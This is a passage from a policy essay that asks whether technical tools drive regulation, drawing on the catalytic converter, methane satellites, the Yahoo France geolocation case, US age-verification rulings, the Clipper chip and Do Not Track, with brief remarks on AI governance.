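Manufacturers asked for the extra year in 1972, and the EPA refused. In February 1973 a federal appeals court, in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, told the agency to reconsider. The judges worried that shutting down a major manufacturer would do more damage than a year's delay. The EPA then granted the year but set interim limits, with stricter ones for California. Most manufacturers met these limits by fitting catalytic converters, which use metals such as platinum to turn carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Because lead ruins the catalyst, the agency also required larger petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from July 1974.

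Most new American cars of model year 1975 had a converter. The full limits took much longer, because Congress and the EPA postponed them again and in 1977 Congress relaxed the one for nitrogen oxides:

| Pollutant | Limit, grams per mile | Original model year | Model year when the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 |

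The law accelerated the research. Before 1970, carmakers had little reason to spend money on cleaner exhausts. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case without a trial. After 1970, suppliers such as Corning and Engelhard had a large market for a better converter and knew when their customers would need it.

But earlier research had made Congress's demand a reasonable gamble. The engineer Eugene Houdry had developed a catalytic converter for cars in the 1950s, though leaded petrol had kept it off the road, and regulators could test compliance on a dynamometer. The law then created customers, whose purchases paid for the rest of the development. Converters also removed a trade-off between cutting emissions and saving fuel. They cleaned the exhaust after it left the engine, so engineers could tune engines for efficiency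 again, and average fuel economy improved in 1975.

AI law already has some gaps of this kind. Reuel and colleagues call for research to close the gap between the technical basis that AI regulation actually has and the one policymakers assume it has. A deadline could help where researchers know roughly what to build and an authority can tell whether they have succeeded. It is less likely to help where nobody has a promising method, or where the only test comes from the regulated company. Even for the converter, which had both advantages, the full limits were delayed by five years or more, which is a long time compared with the pace of AI development.

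### Tools or political will

The most serious doubts concern the premise that decision-makers respond to better techniques. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, Kim (2026) writes, "The state is not failing to govern AI because it lacks the right tools." The internet's basic protocols came out of publicly funded research, so governments kept some influence over it after private companies moved in. Modern AI, in contrast, was built by private companies from the start, and nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024 came from industry. Governments do not know where the technology is heading, and neither do the companies, which discover what their models can do as they make them larger. Kim concludes that AI has no settled direction for governments to steer.

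Kim proposes that governments set the terms on which AI may enter public services, critical infrastructure and decisions about jobs or credit, as they did for genetically modified crops. They could do much of this without new techniques. However, she wants standards for transparency about how developers train and evaluate their most advanced models, and these standards are of limited use unless the evaluations are informative. Seed producers got around the rules on modified crops by switching to radiation and chemicals, which shows that setting terms for a technology requires some understanding of how people might avoid them. Kim's complaint that governments cannot see what AI is becoming is also partly about measurement.

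Methane provides better evidence for her side. Steinhardt writes that operators now repair major leaks within days of detection. The UN Environment Programme uses satellite data to alert governments and companies to leaks, and by July 2026 it had issued more than 5,000 alerts across 33 countries. But only 13% received a response, and the UN had verified just over 40 repairs, according to WAM's *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026). Inger Andersen, who heads the programme, said that with this capability, inaction is a choice rather than an oversight.

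Response rates also differ widely between countries that receive the same kind of alert. Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026) reports that 13 countries had reached a response rate of 80% by November, and that nine of them had answered every alert. These differences probably reflect money, staff and political priorities more than the quality of the satellites. Carbon Mapper (2026), which supplies satellite data that can trace leaks as small as 100 kilograms an hour to a source, acknowledges that "data alone isn't enough". Still, dealing with 46 sources by November had the same climate benefit as taking 26 million cars off the road for a year, and countries and companies would probably have made few of those repairs if nobody had known about the leaks.

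Political will can also change without any new detector or audit method. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of the US Congress. The news outlet Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer also thought AI had decided few votes outside some local contests, so the prospects for AI law improved largely because of voters' views on other subjects.

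AI policy needs both political will and technical means, and adding more of one achieves little when the other is nearly absent. A new majority can pass a bill, but it cannot make watermarks durable or give auditors a test that works. Which of the two is scarcer depends on the measure. Labelling on platforms may mostly lack political will, while verifying what a foreign data centre is doing may lack both.

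A shortage of technical means does not always call for more research. *Regulatory Markets* (2026) describes a "technical deficit" in conventional regulation and a "democratic deficit" in industry standards. It proposes an arrangement between government regulation and self-regulation, in which private regulators, supervised by government, would compete to oversee companies. That might put existing expertise to use sooner than waiting for a new method would. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, goes further and argues that AI policy is too complex and contested for a mainly technical approach, so policymakers should organise it as a process of deliberation. Measuring a hiring system's error rate more precisely may end arguments about the error rate, but it will not make people who disagree about what the system is for agree on a rule.

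### What would show that research caused a policy

Showing that research changed a policy requires connecting a particular technique to a particular decision. The order of events is the easiest thing to check. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)805*, the Commission's 2021 proposal for the methane law already included requirements for importers and a global monitoring tool. The UN launched its satellite alerts later, so they cannot have caused either provision, though earlier satellite observations may have. But timing mostly helps to rule causes out, since a technique can be available for years, as the dynamometer was, before anyone writes a rule that depends on it.

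The reasons decision-makers gave at the time can reveal more. The methane regulation's preamble justifies the import rules by the EU's dependence on imports, which supply 97% of its oil and 90% of its fossil gas, and by the poor data on emissions abroad. It also says that the law builds on the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership, a voluntary reporting framework from 2014. An oil or gas producer that reports at the framework's highest level, with independent verification, satisfies the import rule. The preamble cites the EU's satellite programme only in connection with the monitoring tool. Technical work therefore seems to have shaped the import rule, but that work was a reporting standard, which is less striking than satellite images and isn't mentioned in Steinhardt's essay.

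The reasons officials give for a policy are imperfect evidence of whether research influenced it. Legislators can cite research to support a decision they made on other grounds, and they may never mention a technique that everyone takes for granted. Successive drafts are better evidence, particularly if officials remove a clause as unworkable and restore it after someone demonstrates a way to implement it.

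The hardest question is what would have happened without the tool. One approach is to look at a similar problem where the tool was missing. The EU's methane law covers energy but not farming, which is also a major source of methane. This might be because emissions from herds are more scattered than a pipeline leak and harder to trace to one operator, but it might equally be because farmers are politically powerful. A convincing comparison for AI would need two proposed duties with similar political support, only one of which had a working test. If a legislature adopted that one, then added the other once a test for it became available, with no change of majority in between, it would be hard to deny that the research mattered.

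The postponed methane rules may come close to such an experiment. By January 2028 the Commission must review how well the regulation works, including whether there are enough independent verifiers. If verifiers and compliant fuel are plentiful by 2029 and the rules take effect, that would support the argument that better means of compliance keep a policy viable. The gas-market analyst Seb Kennedy has suggested that the same debate about readiness could recur in 2029. If the rules are postponed again despite plentiful compliant fuel, that would suggest that the main obstacle was a lack of political will.

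## How finding out users' location and age changed internet law

Judges have to give reasons for their decisions, so court cases are a good place to look for evidence that a technique influenced a rule. Two long disputes depended on what a website could find out about its visitors. In one, a French court wanted Yahoo to keep people in France away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. In the other, American legislators wanted to keep children away from online pornography, and the Supreme Court ruled on their laws in 1997, 2004 and 2025.

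### What a website could learn about a visitor

Each packet of data sent over the internet carries the numerical addresses (IP addresses) of its sender and recipient. A website needs the sender's address to reply, but the address doesn't prove who the sender is, how old they are or which country they are in.

In 2000 most home users had no permanent IP address, and their access provider assigned them one from its pool for the length of each connection. The telephone company could work out afterwards which line had used the address, but the website had no access to that record. Domain names were not a reliable guide to location either, since www.yahoo.fr did not correspond to an address on a French network.

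Online publishers had little control over who saw their material. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997) gives the example of a California museum that posted nude photographs by Edward Weston and Robert Mapplethorpe to announce that an exhibition would travel to Baltimore and New York. People in Cincinnati and Beijing could see the photographs too. E-mail users were also hard to identify, because they used aliases or services that hid the sender. The government's own expert agreed that no technology could assure someone writing to a mailing list that only adults were on it.

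An IP address did, however, give a clue to the user's location, because internet authorities assign addresses in blocks to large networks, which pass them down to access providers. Anyone with the right database could trace an address to its provider and often guess the country. The French case depended on how often that guess would be right.

### Yahoo's claim that it could not comply

In 2000, the League Against Racism and Antisemitism (LICRA) and the French Union of Jewish Students sued Yahoo in Paris over Nazi objects that users were auctioning on its American site. Displaying such objects for sale is an offence in France. Yahoo's French site did not offer them, but anyone in France could open the American one. On 22 May, Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to take all necessary measures to "dissuade and make impossible" access to those auctions from France.

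Yahoo replied in July that this was technically impossible. As Greenberg recounts in *A Return to Lilliput* (2003), the company supported its claim with a report from a French internet expert and a declaration from one of its engineers. The judge then appointed a panel of three experts. Each side named one and he chose the third. The panel members were François Wallon from France, Ben Laurie from Britain and Vinton Cerf, an American who had helped design the internet's basic protocols.

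The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) reproduces their findings. The trade association for French access providers told the panel that 20.57% of connections came through providers whose addresses nobody could identify as French. The other 79.43% were identifiable. A survey had also found that the association's members served 87% of people who connected from home. Multiplying the two gives the share of French users whom Yahoo could recognise:

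0.794 × 0.87 ≈ 0.69

The experts reported this as 70%. The figure could be too low, because it counts every customer of a non-member as unidentifiable, though some of them probably had recognisable French addresses. It could also be too high, because the 87% covers only home users, and many large companies ran private networks that hid where their staff were.

The largest group of exceptions, about 20% of users, came from international providers and private networks. AOL's French subscribers, for example, appeared to be in Virginia, because AOL used a network with its headquarters there. A few people hid their addresses with "anonymizer" sites. Several companies that sold location software told the panel that they could solve Yahoo's problem. The experts examined the products and found that one, Infosplit, could not locate AOL's French users and that a rival had the same weakness. According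 to Greenberg, Infosplit was also advising the students' union, so it too had an interest in the panel's conclusions.

Wallon and Laurie proposed asking users with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality on their honour, perhaps only when they searched for the word "Nazi". A cookie, a small file on the user's computer, would save them from answering again. Wallon and Laurie estimated that addresses and declarations together would filter nearly 90% of French users. Addresses alone would filter about 70%, so about two-thirds of the rest would have to tell the truth, although they could lie without penalty. The estimate therefore relied more on an assumption about honesty than on measurement, and Laurie later called the panel's percentages "a rather flaky guess".

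Yahoo also had to recognise the goods. Sellers made this easier by putting the word "Nazi" in their descriptions, because they considered it a selling point. The experts thought about ten keywords would be enough for a good filter, though it would miss anything a seller had not described as Nazi.

### Cerf's objections and the judge's answer

Cerf signed the report but added objections to asking users where they were, starting with the fact that they could lie. A server could not tell in advance who was French, so it would have to ask everybody, and Cerf wondered on what grounds a French court could require that of the rest of the world. Some users would consider the question an invasion of privacy, and it might break European privacy law. Many people refused cookies or deleted them after each session, so sites would have to ask them repeatedly. He concluded that it was not "very feasible"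 to rely on users' locations for the kind of filtering the court wanted.

Wallon and Laurie's plan partly answered this objection, since it questioned only people with ambiguous addresses. But those would have included many Americans, because the addresses of AOL's customers in Virginia and France looked alike. Cerf's point that users could lie also stands, and the judge never really answered it. He noted instead that Cerf had accepted at the hearing that Yahoo could identify users' locations in the proportions the report gave. In a separate note, Cerf had denied that anyone could identify them with a "high degree of reliability". The judge took that phrase to mean well above 70%, so he saw no contradiction between the two statements.

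The judge's best argument was that Yahoo already identified French users, at least roughly, because it showed advertisements in French to people who opened its American auction site from France. Yahoo called the method crude. The judge replied that, if so, the company was either wasting its money or misleading its advertisers, and he believed neither. He also pointed out that Yahoo already refused to auction human organs, drugs, cigarettes and live animals, and that it had produced no convincing study showing that filtering would need much more hardware.

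The judge's reasoning about delivery was weaker. He thought Yahoo could check where a buyer wanted an item sent and stop it from going to France. According to Greenberg, Yahoo's auction service only put the seller in touch with the highest bidder, and the two completed the sale without Yahoo. Yahoo would have had to redesign the service to do what the judge suggested.

On 20 November 2000 the judge gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about $13,000) for each day of delay. He treated a filter that might stop nine in ten users as enough, although Yahoo had been right that no technique could make access from France impossible.

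### What Yahoo and the American courts did next

By early January 2001, Yahoo had announced that it would screen its auctions and remove Nazi and Ku Klux Klan items. Yahoo said the decision had nothing to do with the French ruling, and Greenberg reports that it followed talks with the Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organisation. The judge had suggested much the same remedy because a ban would cost Yahoo very little. The ban also made the argument about locating French users largely irrelevant to the auctions, since nobody in any country could buy the items there.

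Meanwhile, Yahoo asked a federal court in California to declare the French order unenforceable. In 2001 the court did so, ruling that enforcement would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An appeals court dismissed Yahoo's suit in 2006 without deciding the First Amendment question. The American litigation was about whose law applied and what the Constitution protects, and a more accurate filter would not have settled either question.

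Laurie published *An Expert's Apology* the day after the ruling. The judge had first asked the panel whether Yahoo could comply fully, and the panel said no. The judge had also asked how far Yahoo could comply, and the panel gave the percentages in reply. Laurie called the solution "half-assed and trivially avoidable" and told readers how to get round it. He still thought that the French court had jurisdiction. He also thought the outcome was a natural one, because the filter would help law-abiding people obey the law, and others could break it just as they can slash tyres.

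Some lawyers worried about how other countries would use the precedent. David Loundy, an internet law specialist, asked whether every company would now need 42 geographical filters, or 420. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith replied that multinational companies had always obeyed different laws in different places, and that imperfect filters would let countries take reasonable steps to keep content out. He expected the internet to become more geographically filtered, and it did. Video services, for example, now routinely use IP addresses to restrict films to countries where they hold the rights.

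### Age checks in 1997 and 2004

The Communications Decency Act of 1996, a US law meant to protect children, made it a crime to send "indecent" messages to anyone under 18 or to display "patently offensive" material where they could see it. The penalty was up to two years in prison. Speakers had a defense if they had required a credit card or an adult access code, or had taken effective steps to keep minors out, including "any method which is feasible under available technology".

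In *Reno* the Supreme Court relied on a trial court's detailed findings about the available ways to check a user's age. For e-mail, newsgroups and chat rooms, there was "no effective way to determine the identity or the age" of a user. Websites could ask for a credit card or a password, but card companies would verify a card only as part of a sale or for a fee. Requiring cards was workable for commercial pornographers, but it would have forced many free sites to close and shut out adults without credit cards. Passwords discouraged visitors, and the government had offered no evidence that the person using a card or password was really over 18.

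The government also suggested that speakers could label indecent material so that software could block it. The Court called this defence illusory because the software did not exist and a speaker could not know whether the recipient would use it. It struck down the ban on indecent and patently offensive material partly for these technical reasons, but also because Congress had not defined its terms, had made no exception for work of artistic or educational value, and had held no hearings on the provisions before passing them.

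Justice O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist, wrote a separate opinion that made the law's validity depend much more directly on technology. She saw the Act as an attempt to create "adult zones" like those states had long enforced in the physical world. Such zones depend on geography and identity, because a child has to enter a club to see the show, and a doorman can see that the customer is a child. Online, people could hide their identities, so a speaker could avoid prosecution only by saying nothing indecent.

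But O'Connor, citing Lessig, wrote that cyberspace was "malleable". Website operators were already building gateways that required a credit card or adult identification number, though the gateways were not yet available to every website and were only becoming feasible for chat rooms. She therefore agreed that the ban on displaying indecent material was unconstitutional on the internet "as it exists in 1997", but wrote that the prospects for eventually zoning the internet were promising. Legislators could reasonably have read this as an invitation to try again once the gateways had spread.

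Congress soon tried again with the Child Online Protection Act of 1998, which covered only commercial websites and only material that was "harmful to minors", a term it defined much more carefully. Age checks were again a defence. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), five justices, including Clarence Thomas, voted to keep the law blocked. O'Connor was one of the four who dissented.

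This time the main obstacle was a competing technique. Under strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American free-speech law, the government has to show that no less restrictive method would work as well. The challengers proposed filtering software, which parents could install at home without making anyone else identify themselves. Filters could also cover e-mail and block material from abroad, which the Act did not affect and which one witness had estimated at 40% of the harmful material. Age checks that relied on credit cards could fail because some minors had cards of their own.

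Congress had set up a commission to compare the options, and its scores for effectiveness did not help the government's case:

| Method | Effectiveness score |
|---|---|
| Filter on the provider's server | 7.4 |
| Filter on the user's computer | 6.5 |
| Independent check of adult identification | 5.9 |
| Credit card check | 5.5 |

This evidence was weaker than it looks. The trial court had heard nothing about how often filters blocked the wrong pages or missed ones they should have blocked, and the government lost on the point because it had the burden of proof. The findings were also five years old, and the number of computers hosting internet services had since grown from about 37 million to 233 million. The Court sent the case back for a trial with up-to-date evidence. The government lost again, and the law never took effect. Better technology had given legislators another option, which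 made the one they preferred harder to defend.

### Why the Texas law survived

Texas passed its own law in 2023, requiring commercial websites to verify that visitors are at least 18 if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Sites that do not comply risk fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Easley's *Screening Speech* (2026). The Supreme Court upheld the requirement by six votes to three on 27 June 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*). Justice Thomas wrote the majority opinion.

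The Court applied a different test, intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It did not say that age checks had improved enough since 2004 to pass the old test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025), the majority reasoned that minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, so a state may keep them away from it, and that checking adults' ages burdens adults only incidentally. The majority distinguished the two earlier federal laws as effectively bans, because they offered age checks only as a defence to prosecution.

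The legal test determined which technical evidence mattered. The majority accepted that persuading parents to install filters might be "equally or more effective" than age checks. That possibility had been enough to block the federal law in 2004, but it made no difference under intermediate scrutiny, which did not require Texas to choose the least restrictive method.

The majority did discuss changes in technology. It contrasted the period of the earlier cases with a time when 95% of American teenagers have access to a smartphone, according to a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). But this is mostly evidence that the problem has grown, and it does little to show whether age checks have improved.

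The available techniques mattered more when the Court applied its test. It approved the methods in the Texas law partly because they were "already in use by pornographic sites and other industries", as quoted by SCOTUSblog. Some of those sites had long checked ages, and the Court treated this as evidence that the checks would not scare off every adult. If no workable check had existed, the law would have been close to a ban, and the Court could hardly have called the burden on adults incidental. So workable techniques were probably necessary to the result, but they do not explain why the Court lowered the standard.

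Justice Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, would have kept strict scrutiny. She called the majority mistaken for claiming "that the internet has changed too much to follow our precedents' lead". She thought a law like this one might well pass the stricter test, and she did not say that Texas should lose. Texas would have had to show that it was limiting no more adult speech than necessary, so the accuracy and privacy of the available age checks would have mattered more under her approach than under the majority's.

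### Privacy and the spread of state laws

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that the majority's comparison with shops understates the burden of online checks. A shop assistant glances at a driving licence and hands it back, whereas a website might keep the document a visitor has to submit. Kagan similarly argued that adults would have to give information about themselves and their viewing habits to a company that might sell it, lose it to hackers or receive a subpoena for it.

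EFF also argued that the growth of the internet, which the majority had used to justify age checks, counts against them. Far more adults are online than in the 1990s, so an age check now burdens far more lawful reading. Some of those adults have no photo identification. The majority did not think the stigma attached to pornography should exempt the industry from regulation, but stigma is only part of the objection. Even someone who feels no shame about visiting a website may not trust it with their driving licence.

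Further research could reduce this problem. Cryptographers have designed checks that let people prove they are over 18 without revealing who they are. If such checks became cheap and common, states could better answer the privacy objection, although users would still have to trust whoever issued the proof. The Texas ruling puts little pressure on states to adopt these checks, since the Court has already approved more intrusive methods.

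By August 2025, more than 20 states had laws requiring age checks for sexual material, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a bill in Congress would have required them nationwide. A federal appeals court had already relied on the Texas decision to order a ruling in favour of a nearly identical Indiana law. EFF counted about two dozen state laws, not all of them in force. At least three of them set no minimum for how much of a site's content must be sexual, so they could cover a site with very little sexual material.

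It is less clear how much further the ruling extends. The *Harvard Law Review* comment argues that it should have little effect elsewhere, because sexual material is the only kind that the Constitution protects for adults and not for children. In 2011 the Court refused to treat violent video games the same way. Calvert (2025) argued for a narrow reading in *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton Is Narrow*, while the Court was considering a Mississippi law on age checks and parental consent. The next day the Court let Mississippi enforce its law while the litigation continued, without ruling on whether it was constitutional.

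The state laws also depend on the technique from the Yahoo case. A website that does not want to check ages in Texas can block visitors who appear to be there, and EFF reports that many sites have done so in response to such laws. Visitors can evade the block with a virtual private network, which hides their location, as anonymizers did in 2000. Others go to foreign sites that ignore the law. Legislators have kept passing these laws anyway, as the French judge went ahead with his order, because they want to make access harder and do not need to stop everyone.

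### Who built the tools

Businesses were already using most of the techniques in these cases before a court considered them. Yahoo located French users to sell advertising. Pornographic websites that charged for access gave customers passwords as an age check, and a credit card check was practical mainly where the customer was already paying by card. This helps explain why nobody had built an affordable age check for free websites, which had no payment to attach it to. The lack of one troubled the Court in 1997.

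Greenberg describes a market for location software that existed soon after the French ruling. The software traced a message's route and compared the result with databases of addresses, with a reported accuracy of 80% to 99%. Companies sold it for targeted marketing as well as for compliance with local laws. The panel had warned that location might become harder to determine as providers became more international and users more protective of their privacy. But businesses had good reasons to keep paying for better tools, whatever the courts decided.

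The cases are therefore better evidence that techniques affect rules than that researchers can change rules by building techniques. The experts who worked for a court or a legislature made a more modest contribution by measuring what existing tools could do. Before the Paris panel reported, the judge had only the parties' conflicting claims about whether Yahoo could comply. The report gave him a rough percentage for how well the tools worked, and he could decide whether it was good enough. Similarly, a commission scored filters and age checks, and in 2004 five Supreme Court justices used its scores against the law that had created the commission.

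The judges could not determine from such measurements how much inconvenience for adults a given gain in protection for children justifies, or whether a French court may regulate an American website. Thomas voted to block the federal law in 2004 and wrote the opinion upholding the Texas one 21 years later. Age checks had become more common by then, but the Court changed the test, so nobody can tell from its decision how good the checks would have had to be to pass the old one.

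## Early internet measures that failed or did not settle the outcome

The judges in the Yahoo and age-check cases had to consider what websites could do, so those cases favour the idea that techniques shape rules. Other early internet policies fit it less well. In 1994 a researcher broke a central part of an American encryption scheme, but the government still pursued the same aim for three more years. By 2012 every major browser offered a privacy signal, which many websites ignored. Spam continued after Congress passed a law against it in 2003.

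### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government listen when it had legal authority. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, designed the chip's cipher and kept it secret. The previous year AT&T had announced a device that would encrypt calls on ordinary telephones. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) reports that officials worried criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The officials persuaded AT&T to switch to Clipper and agreed to buy many of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each.

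Clipper was voluntary, but American law classed encryption products as munitions, which companies needed a licence to export. The government let companies export Clipper products freely but made clear that it would not license encryption it could not break.

Two Clipper phones began each call by agreeing on a session key, the secret number that scrambles that call. The chip also sent a "law enforcement access field", which contained the session key encrypted with another key unique to the chip. The government would keep a copy of the chip's key in two halves, one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other at the Treasury, so that neither agency could use it alone. Investigators authorized to wiretap a call would intercept the field along with the call, obtain both halves of the chip's key and recover the session key. This arrangement, in which someone other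 than the user holds a copy of the key, is called "key escrow".

Investigators could not use the scheme if a phone sent a false field, so the receiving chip checked the field before decrypting a call. Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, experimented with a related device obtained from the NSA and found in 1994 that the check used only 16 bits, which allows 65,536 possibilities. The cipher that protected the call had an 80-bit key, which allows about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Clipper therefore protected callers well against eavesdroppers but gave the government only a weak guarantee of access, because a skilled user could keep the strong encryption and make the government's copy of the key useless.

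NIST said in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, released on 2 June 1994, that the government had known users could defeat the access feature with enough effort. It quoted Blaze's estimate that his technique could add 28 minutes to the start of a call, and said people avoiding wiretaps would more likely buy a different device or add a second layer of encryption. This was a fair answer to Blaze, but it defended the policy poorly because critics were already asking why a sophisticated criminal would use a code to which the government held the keys, and NIST had just described two easy ways to avoid government access.

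### Why the government gave up key escrow

Blaze's finding made the front page of the *New York Times*. About seven weeks later, on 20 July 1994, Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell, who opposed Clipper, that the chip was a standard for telephones and not for computer or video networks. Gore (1994) offered to work with industry on a cheaper, voluntary and exportable system that could run in software and would not depend on a secret cipher.

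Observers disagreed about how much had changed. The Los Angeles Times' *Effort to Control Computer Data Encoding Ended* (1994) called the letter a significant victory for the American software industry, and EFF concluded that Clipper had no future in the digital world. Senator Patrick Leahy, who also opposed the chip, thought the letter was hardly news, because the administration still embraced key escrow.

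Leahy turned out to be right about the administration's intentions. In 1995 and 1996 it proposed new versions of key escrow in which private companies would hold the keys. In October 1996 it offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to build products that allowed key recovery. The usual limit had been 40 bits, so the offer allowed 65,536 times as many possible keys. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to develop such products, though it is unclear how many meant to finish them. The administration gave up on key escrow around late 1997, and in September 1999 it lifted nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption products.

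*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) calls Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" for Clipper, but also describes how the government continued to pursue key escrow. Whether the discovery helped to end even that one design is uncertain, because opposition was strong before Blaze published. Only two of the 320 comments that NIST received in 1993 were favourable, and in a poll in March 1994, 80% of Americans opposed the chip. In July, Gore promised features that addressed industry's complaints about cost, secrecy and exports, but not the flaw Blaze had found, which engineers could probably have fixed with a longer check.

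*A Milestone in Encryption Control*, by Jarvis and Martin, is the most direct attempt to find out why key escrow failed. They requested 55 interviews with people who had worked on the policy or fought it. About 30% responded and just over 20% consented. In early 2021 they asked everyone who had consented the same questions, including what had decided the outcome. Most pointed to industry's fear that foreign customers would refuse to buy products to which the American government held the keys. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the Clinton administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor".

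Jarvis and Martin conclude that technical arguments "probably only had at most a minor impact". Their reasons are that no interviewee named Blaze's research as decisive, that key escrow was still government policy three years after he published, and that officials could accept a technical weakness if they thought the benefits justified it.

Some interviewees and other writers have explained the failure differently:

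- Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said the main driver was a series of court rulings. In 1996, for example, a federal judge in California held that the constitutional protection of free speech covers source code. But McConnell recalled that the policy papers sent to senior officials and the president never mentioned these cases as relevant.
- An earlier study, from 2003, suggested that the White House retreated because Congress would otherwise have forced it to. However, none of the encryption bills from that period became law, and the interviewees gave Congress little weight.
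- Two privacy advocates stressed foreign governments. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. This supports the explanation based on industry's fears, since an international agreement might have kept foreign markets open.
- Blaze wrote in 2011 that his paper may have hastened Clipper's end but that key escrow would have failed anyway. A central store of keys would have tempted thieves, and Clipper required special hardware when encryption in software was becoming almost free.

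What eleven people remember more than twenty years later is modest evidence, especially since several had worked for the companies and campaigns that won. But McConnell had no obvious reason to exaggerate industry's influence, and he was better placed than most to see it.

The conclusion about technical arguments is less convincing, because industry's case depended on technical facts. In 1993 a software trade association counted 143 encryption products made outside the United States, compared with 133 American ones. If strong encryption had been hard to make, foreign customers would have had no alternative to American products. It was easy to make partly because academics had been publishing on cryptography since 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman showed how people who had never met could communicate securely. Research therefore did a great deal to defeat key escrow, mostly by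 creating a product that people around the world wanted to buy, and much less by exposing a flaw in the government's chip.

Technical criticism also became broader. In 1997 a group of experts including Blaze and Diffie examined key recovery in general and concluded that any such system would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than one without it. Improving the chip would not have fixed these problems. Jim Dempsey, one of the interviewees, said the report "stopped the government from saying we know what we're doing. Trust us." He had worked for the organisation that convened the experts, so he may overrate the report's influence.

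Officials also seem to have accepted without testing it industry's forecast that key escrow would ruin foreign sales. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, said that nobody looked closely at the claim. He suggested that each country could have held the keys for products sold there. But he said that nobody relied on the NSA for market research, so the agency could hardly contradict Microsoft about what customers would buy.

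### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was technically much simpler than Clipper. A browser with the setting on sends every website it visits a signal that the user does not want to be tracked. The University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) dates the proposal to 2009 and reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, soon backed it. At the time, advertisers offered an opt-out that relied on cookies, which was unreliable and created its own privacy risks.

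Firefox added the signal in 2011, and by 2012 all the major browsers had it. Mozilla (2012), which makes Firefox, reported that 8.6% of the browser's desktop users had turned it on. Mozilla (2013) later put the share at about 11% worldwide and 17% in the United States, and estimated that Firefox users were sending more than 135 million signals a day.

Browsers could easily send the Do Not Track signal, but websites typically had no legal duty to obey it, as SC Media's *Mozilla retires 'Do Not Track' option from Firefox browser* explains, and many made money from tracking. From 2011, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, brought advertisers, browser makers and privacy advocates together to agree on what the signal should mean. Jonathan Mayer, a privacy advocate who took part, complained in AdExchanger's *Privacy Advocate Jonathan Mayer Has Had It With Do Not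 Track* that the advertising side refused to negotiate. Microsoft complicated matters by switching the signal on by default, which let websites argue that it did not express anyone's choice. IAPP's *DNT 2.0* mocked this default as requiring unspecified companies not to do something that nobody had defined.

The failure of an earlier W3C standard should have been a warning. That standard let websites describe their privacy practices in a form that browsers could compare with a user's preferences. Microsoft's browsers supported it too, but it failed because companies ignored or gamed it and few consumers took an interest.

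W3C specified what complying with Do Not Track would involve, but too few companies adopted the practices, according to W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope*. A main aim of the working group's final phase was to show that Do Not Track could manage the consent that EU privacy law requires, according to W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group* page. That effort also failed to attract enough support, and the group closed on 17 January 2019. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year, and Mozilla removed it from Firefox in version 135.

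Mozilla now directs users to Global Privacy Control, another browser signal, which asks websites not to sell or share a user's data. According to TechPowerUp's *Firefox Ditches 'Do Not Track' Feature in Version 135* (2024), California, Colorado and Connecticut require websites to honour it. Mozilla's *How do I turn on the Do Not Track feature?* says that a growing number of sites respect Global Privacy Control.

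The two signals work in almost the same way, so a technical advance cannot explain why websites treat them differently. The obvious explanation is the law, although websites may also find the newer signal easier to accept because it does not appear to stop them from collecting data for their own use. The comparison is evidence against the strong claim that technical work is the main bottleneck, since a working tool achieved little for years, until some legislatures required websites to honor a similar one.

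But the signal is useful to those legislatures because it lets people who have a legal right to refuse the sale of their data do so once, instead of finding the right button on every website they visit. An investigator can also test whether a site complies by sending the signal and checking how the site responds. Browsers can also protect users without the cooperation of websites. Mayer was optimistic about privacy even as the talks failed, because browsers were developing their own countermeasures against tracking. Such tools are closer to what Lessig meant by code that regulates, since a tracker cannot simply choose to ignore them.

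### Was spam ungovernable?

In *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet*, Coyne (2026) argues that American legislators chose a weak law against spam, and that people later wrongly concluded from its failure that the technology puts some online conduct beyond the reach of law.

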